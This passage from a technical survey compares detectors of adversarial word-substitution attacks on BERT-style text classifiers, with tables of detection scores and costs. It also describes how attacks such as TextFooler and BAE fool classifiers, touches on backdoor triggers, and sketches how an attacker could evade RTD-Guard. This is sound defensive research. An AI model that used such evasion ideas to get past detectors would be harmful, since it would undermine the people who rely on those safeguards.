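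Replacing many words at once avoids this problem. If RS&V cancels each swap with 80% probability, it removes 3.2 of the 4 on average, and the wrong class ends up 2 behind. Real synonyms won't cancel swaps so cleanly, but the advantage over single-word tests remains.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested WDR on PWWS attacks that continued until the wrong class reached a set score. On AG News, WDR's F1 held steady until the required score passed 60%, but it had dropped to 25.0% at a required score of 90%, where VoteTRANS still had 79.2%. Only 19 adversarial examples reached that level, so the exact figures are unreliable. On IMDb, which had enough texts for a comparison, VoteTRANS's lead over WDR grew from 4.2 to 18.4 points as the required score rose. Like WDR, VoteTRANS changes one word at a time, so much of its lead may come from the votes of a support model that the attack never targeted.

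Single-word tests can fail in the opposite way when the original text was unstable. DistilBERT correctly labelled the line "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" as negative, but 29 of 39 one-word replacements changed its prediction. After PWWS altered the line to "your child will be occupied for 72 minutes", only 1 of 42 replacements did. The altered text was more stable than the original, and VoteTRANS missed the attack. In this Rotten Tomatoes test, 40.7% of the attacks that VoteTRANS missed came from such easily flipped originals.

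### Query counts and later comparisons

The table lists the number of queries for texts of about 43 words (AG News) and 242 words (IMDb). The VoteTRANS figures include queries to one support model, which make up half of the maximum.

| Detector | Queries per text | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RS&V | copies + 1 | 26 | 26 |
| WDR | words + 1 | about 44 | about 243 |
| VoteTRANS, maximum | words × replacements × classifiers | 911 | 5,166 |
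| VoteTRANS, measured average | – | 216 | 1,151 |

Nguyen-Son and colleagues state that FGWS queries the classifier once per word, but the FGWS algorithm needs only two queries. VoteTRANS makes fewer queries than its maximum because it discards unsuitable replacements and stops at the first suspicious word. On IMDb, it still averages about as many queries as TextFooler uses to attack a long review.

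That average comes from a test in which half the texts were adversarial. VoteTRANS cannot stop early on an unaltered text, so it must check every word. Judging by the running times, an unaltered IMDb review takes roughly 2,250 queries, and nearly all reviews on a real site are unaltered. Checking only the most important 5% of words cuts the average to 61 queries and lowers F1 on IMDb from 95.4% to 94.7%. This setting looks better for most uses.

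Recent comparisons include WDR but mostly omit the voting methods. In papers from 2023 and 2025, WDR performed worse than detectors that fill masked gaps with a language model. In the 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, WDR detected between 91.4% and 100% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 10%, and it beat FGWS in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Their detector, RTD-Guard, used two queries per text and had a higher AUC than WDR in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

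Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of their accuracy results because it needs too many queries, and they didn't include RS&V, so neither has a current ranking. Their comparison also has no dataset of single sentences, the kind of text on which WDR raised the most false alarms.

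## Detectors that find suspect words from context

A substitute can be common in the training data and still look out of place in its sentence. RTD-Guard (Zhu et al., March 2026) looks for words that don't fit their context. Like FGWS, it needs only two queries per text, but it selects suspect words with a language model instead of a table of word counts.

### A model trained to spot replaced words

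RTD stands for replaced token detection, the training task introduced in *ELECTRA* (2020). The training uses two networks and ordinary text:

1. A program masks some tokens at random, typically 15%.
2. The first network, the generator, fills each gap with a plausible word.
3. The second network, the discriminator, estimates for every token the probability D that it is the original.

The discriminator's loss for each token is −ln D if the token is original and −ln(1 − D) if it is a replacement, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the token is original. When D = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for an original token and 2.30 for a replacement. If the generator happens to pick the original word, the token counts as original.

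Like the generator, an attacker replaces words in ordinary text, so Zhu and colleagues use the trained discriminator without training it further on attacks. However, the generator fills random gaps, while an attacker picks the words that matter most to the classifier. BAE's substitutions should be the most similar to the generator's, since BERT proposes them in much the same way.

Researchers had already used ELECTRA against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants trigger words in the training data to control a classifier later. *BFClass* (2021) used ELECTRA's discriminator to find the triggers. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), adding ELECTRA as a second check cleared many harmless texts that the first check had wrongly flagged, but it also let some poisoned ones through. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA only to rank the tokens and bases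 its decision on the change in the victim's score.

### The procedure and an example

RTD-Guard has four steps:

1. The discriminator gives every token in the text X a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which produces X'.
3. It submits X and X' to the victim classifier and reads the score of the class y predicted for X.
4. It flags the text if (f(X)_y − f(X')_y)² exceeds 0.09, which means that the score moved by more than 0.3.

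Because the change in the score is squared, a rise counts as much as an equal fall, whereas FGWS flags only falls. A rise of more than 0.3 is possible only if the score started below 0.7.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, BERT classed an AG News text about an email scam as science and technology with a score of 0.97. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then classed the text as world news with a score of 0.54.

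RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter", which ELECTRA's tokenizer had split in two. It also masked "chief" in "police chief", which the attack had not changed. The printed example has four masks, although the setting is five. BERT classed the masked text as science and technology with a score of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The score change is at least 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50. Its square is at least 0.25, well above 0.09, so RTD-Guard flags the text.

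The detector never recovered "fraud squad chief". BERT presumably classified the text correctly from "e-mail scam" and "phishing", which the attack had not changed. "Leiter" is German for "leader", so FGWS might have had trouble finding an English synonym for it.

Masking five words can restore the original prediction even when the attack changed more than five. In a report on Olympic cycling, the attack changed 11 words and moved BERT's prediction from sports to science and technology, with a score of 0.63. After RTD-Guard masked five of the 11, the prediction returned to sports with a score of 0.98.

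### Detection results

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on BERT classifiers with the 2022 benchmark. The table gives its AUC, with the best AUC among the six other detectors in brackets.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 98.4 (97.2) | 98.3 (96.9) | 97.8 (95.8) | 97.5 (96.3) |
| IMDb | 98.3 (96.6) | 98.0 (95.6) | 98.1 (95.7) | 96.5 (98.0) |
| Yelp | 98.5 (97.9) | 98.6 (97.3) | 98.3 (97.4) | 98.9 (98.2) |

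Zhu and colleagues report that RTD-Guard is best in 11 of the 12 combinations on AUC, F1 and the true positive rate at 10% false positives. The figures support this, except for a three-way tie at a true positive rate of 100% for TF-adj on Yelp. The leads in AUC are small, 0.6 to 2.4 points, but several of the competing detectors need access to the classifier's internals or many more queries.

The exception is TF-adj on IMDb, where RTD-Guard came third. The best detector there was RDE, which Yoo and colleagues released with the benchmark. RDE measures how typical the classifier's internal representation of a text is. TF-adj makes inconspicuous changes, so they should be harder to spot for a detector that looks for out-of-place words.

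That doesn't explain why RTD-Guard caught every TF-adj example on AG News and Yelp at a false positive rate of 10%. TF-adj may succeed mostly on texts the classifier already scored with low confidence, where masking almost any five tokens would move the score. Masking five random tokens would test this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Running times

Zhu and colleagues also timed the detectors on 2,444 AG News texts, using one graphics card.

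| Method | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Victim classifier alone | 8.9 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 |
| RDE | 63.9 |
| FGWS | 78.3 |
| GradMask | 168.3 |
| WDR | 384.1 |

RTD-Guard takes about 14 milliseconds per text, and its two queries take up half of that time. WDR takes about as long as one would expect for 44 queries per text.

FGWS's time of 78.3 seconds is less informative. Its two queries should take about 18 seconds, so it presumably spends most of that time finding replacements. FGWS gives a word the same replacement in every text, so a user could compute the replacements once and store them. FGWS might then be faster than RTD-Guard, though it would still detect fewer attacks.

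A smaller ELECTRA model saves little time. RTD-Guard's standard version uses a discriminator with 335 million parameters. A version with 14 million takes 28.8 seconds and still reaches an AUC of 95.1 to 98.4, higher than WDR's in 8 of the 12 combinations. The middle version, with 110 million parameters, matches or beats the largest in 5 of the 12, although Zhu and colleagues say detection improves steadily with size.

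### What to put in place of a suspect word

Zhu and colleagues repeated the AG News tests with three alternatives to masking. They replaced the suspect tokens with an unknown-word token, deleted them, or had ELECTRA's generator predict a word for each gap. The figures are AUC values.

| Treatment | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
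| Deletion | 97.6 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Predicted word | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 |

The treatments differ by at most 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding the right words matters more than how the detector neutralises them.

If that holds generally, FGWS doesn't need synonyms. It could mask every rare word, not just misspellings, which would stop it from turning "wholeheartedly" into "disagree". Masking would not help with common substitutes, because FGWS never selects them. Against BAE on AG News, FGWS has an AUC of 71.6, while RTD-Guard has at least 96.5 with any of the four treatments. Most of that gap probably comes from which words each detector selects.

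However, the experiment doesn't include synonyms from a thesaurus, and it covers only news topics. A replacement with the opposite meaning seldom changes the topic of a news story, but it can reverse the sentiment of a film review. A language model filling the gap in "the acting was ___" could choose either "superb" or "dreadful". The choice of treatment may therefore matter more for sentiment classification, and a bad synonym may do more harm than any of the four treatments tested.

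Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) come close to testing FGWS with masks in *GradMask*. They trained classifiers that accept only the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary and mask every other word. This lowered accuracy on unaltered text by only 0.2 to 3.6 points, but PWWS attacks reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 7.6% and 30.8%.

Between 44% and 72% of the attack's substitutes were frequent words. The rest must have reached the classifier as masks, so an attacker could erase any word by swapping it for a rare one. The experiment shows that attacks can succeed without rare words. Mozes and colleagues had found that attacks weakened when each substitute had to be as common as the original, but that is a tighter restriction than the one here. Because these classifiers received only the masked text, the experiment doesn't show how well a detector would do by comparing scores before and after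 masking.

### GradMask and the words that carry the meaning

Moon and colleagues' own detector, GradMask, also masks suspect words and squares the score change, but it uses gradients to choose the words. For each word, it computes how strongly a tiny change in the word's embedding would affect the classifier's loss, which measures error and is computed here as if the predicted class were correct. It then masks the one to three words with the largest gradients. GradMask needs access to the classifier's internals but doesn't need to be trained on sample attacks.

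GradMask had a higher AUC than FGWS in 33 of 36 tests on IMDb, AG News and SST-2. FGWS had the higher AUC in the other three, all against the PWWS attack, which uses the same thesaurus as FGWS. The difference was largest for the BAE attack. When set to catch 95% of BAE's examples against RoBERTa on IMDb, GradMask wrongly flagged 8.9% of the unaltered texts and FGWS wrongly flagged 94.1%.

Moon and colleagues report that squaring the score change raised the AUC on IMDb from 71.2 to 95.5. This is puzzling because squaring doesn't change how falls in score rank against each other, so it can affect the AUC only through texts whose score rose after masking. Either there were many such texts, or the two runs differed in some other way.

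The number of masks involves a trade-off. These are the mean squared score changes for RoBERTa on IMDb:

| Words masked | Attacked texts | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.043 |

Masking up to three suspect words changes the classifier's score much more for attacked reviews than for unaltered ones. On SST-2, whose texts are shorter, the AUC fell slightly, from 85.5 with one masked word to 84.1 with three. Zhu and colleagues masked still more words and found that GradMask's F1 dropped notably, mainly because it flagged more unaltered texts. RTD-Guard's F1 stayed the same or improved.

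Their explanation is that gradients find the words the current prediction depends on. These are often the attacker's substitutes in an attacked text, but in an unaltered text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as "moving" and "funny" in a favourable review. Masking one of them may do no harm because the others remain, but masking all of them removes the evidence for the correct label. ELECTRA ranks words by how badly they fit the context, so in unaltered text it tends to pick names and connecting words instead.

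Moon and colleagues' results on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles in which one or two words decide the answer, fit this explanation. GradMask's AUC there was only 60.8, though the classifier's accuracy of only 72% probably contributed to the low score.

They also tried masking every word in turn and keeping the largest score change. On AG News, this reduced the AUC from 94.0 to 73.7, because the scores of unaltered texts also changed a lot, with a mean squared change of 0.41. This result is hard to reconcile with those for WDR, which also masks one word at a time and does well on AG News. The test used only 100 pairs of texts.

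*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* presents GradMLMD, a detector that uses gradients to skip unimportant words. It masks the remaining words and has a language model fill in the gaps.

GradMask and RTD-Guard both mask words and square the score change, so comparing them roughly tests Zhu and colleagues' claim about finding the right words. On AG News, RTD-Guard's AUC is 2.0 to 3.8 points higher, which is more than the difference between treatments. But RTD-Guard masks five tokens while GradMask masked one or two in these tests, so the detectors differ in more than their choice of words. Beyond a few examples, Zhu and colleagues don't report how often ELECTRA finds the altered words.

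### Conditions that RTD-Guard's tests leave out

GradMask's scores show how much the test design can matter. For BAE attacks on BERT with AG News, Moon and colleagues report an AUC of 75.3, while Zhu and colleagues report 94.5. The difference probably comes from how the unaltered texts were chosen. Moon and colleagues paired each adversarial example with its original. BAE can flip only a few AG News texts, and as in WDR's tests, the classifier's predictions on these are probably unstable even before the attack. Zhu and colleagues used a benchmark that draws the unaltered texts separately, which is closer to ordinary use, but RTD-Guard might score considerably lower in a paired test.

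All the published results for RTD-Guard appear to come from Zhu and colleagues, so an independent test would be valuable. They attacked only BERT, although they say the method generalises across models. They also list the IMDb classifier's accuracy as 99.0%, whereas Moon and colleagues measured 91.8% for BERT. If the classifier gave the unaltered reviews unusually high confidence scores, false alarms would be rarer in their tests than in practice.

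RTD-Guard may work poorly on single sentences. Five masks cover about 3% of a median IMDb review and 11% of an AG News text, if each token is a word. In a 16-word SST-2 text, they would cover 31% of the words and could easily hide the one that decides the label. Fewer masks might work better there.

Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks that swap whole words. ELECTRA would probably rate the fragments of "terrib1e" as out of place, but masking them doesn't restore "terrible". Moon and colleagues tested GradMask on misspellings in AG News and got AUCs of 85.6 with RoBERTa and 75.8 with DistilBERT. That is better than flagging low prediction scores (65.8 and 70.7) but well below GradMask's results for TextFooler.

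RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work reliably across languages, and publicly available discriminators come mostly from the ELECTRA family.

An online service may not accept a mask token either, since a classifier that isn't built like BERT could treat it as ordinary characters. The detector's owner could delete the suspect words instead, which lowered AUC by 0.8 to 1.3 points in the AG News test.

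Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker queries only the victim classifier. But ELECTRA is public, so an attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could also run ELECTRA and discard any substitute that it ranks among the five most suspicious tokens. Zhu and colleagues don't test this attack.

### Measuring the embedding instead of the score

Masking can also reveal an attack through the classifier's internal representation of the text. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how far this representation moves when they mask a word. GPS works as follows:

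1. Average the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer over all tokens, which gives one embedding e(X) for the text.
2. Rank the words by importance. Gradients worked best for this.
3. Mask the 20 most important words one at a time, and compute the embedding of each masked text.
4. For each masked word, record its importance and its sensitivity, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.
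5. Pass these pairs of numbers, in the order of the text, to a small BiLSTM that labels the text as attacked or unaltered.

In the paper's illustration, an attack changes "severely awful" to "severely terrible". Masking "terrible" moves the embedding by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original moves it by 0.014. The averages over all experiments are also 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones.

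Tuck and Verma say the attacker's words are more sensitive than naturally important words. Their averages don't show this, because they include all the masked words, whether altered or not. When Tuck and Verma masked words chosen by gradient, attacked texts were 1.93 times as sensitive as unaltered ones. The ratio was 1.88 when they masked random words, so the whole attacked text seems to be less stable.

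They tested GPS on two word-substitution attacks and on DeepWordBug, which misspells words. BERT-Attack (2020), like BAE, takes its substitutes from BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent, with words ranked by gradient. DeBERTa is a later model based on BERT.

| Dataset | Victim | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | RoBERTa | 84.5 | 88.7 | 89.5 |
| AG News | DeBERTa | 83.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
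| IMDb | RoBERTa | 84.5 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
| IMDb | DeBERTa | 75.5 | 85.9 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 83.6 | 89.9 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | DeBERTa | 87.0 | 91.7 | 93.1 |

GPS averages over 85% accuracy, as the abstract states, but doesn't reach that level in five of the six BERT-Attack tests. It is most accurate on misspellings, which FGWS can hardly detect. Tuck and Verma compared GPS with TextShield, which they had to rebuild because its code was unavailable, and with a detector that measures how sharply the classifier's loss changes around a text. GPS beat both in all six DeepWordBug tests, but one or the other beat GPS in every BERT-Attack test, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly.

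The paper has no direct comparison with FGWS, WDR, GradMask or RTD-Guard, so it doesn't show whether GPS is better than any of them.

Tuck and Verma also checked whether ranking the altered words higher improves detection, which bears on Zhu and colleagues' claim. They correlated ranking quality with the detector's accuracy across four ways of ranking words. The rank correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which is indistinguishable from zero. Finding the altered words therefore seems to matter for detecting word substitutions but not misspellings. On IMDb, masking random words detected DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy.

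GPS needs more than RTD-Guard does. It requires access to the classifier's internals, and it processes 20 masked versions of each text, although five gave over 98% of the F1 obtained with 50. The BiLSTM also needs attacked texts for training. Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 texts for training and validation in each setting, half of them attacked.

GPS doesn't always work well on attacks it wasn't trained on. It detected DeepWordBug with an F1 of 91.5% after training on TextFooler. But when it was trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, its F1 on BERT-Attack's word substitutions was only 64.9%. Training it on misspellings alone is therefore a poor choice for a defender who expects both kinds of attack.
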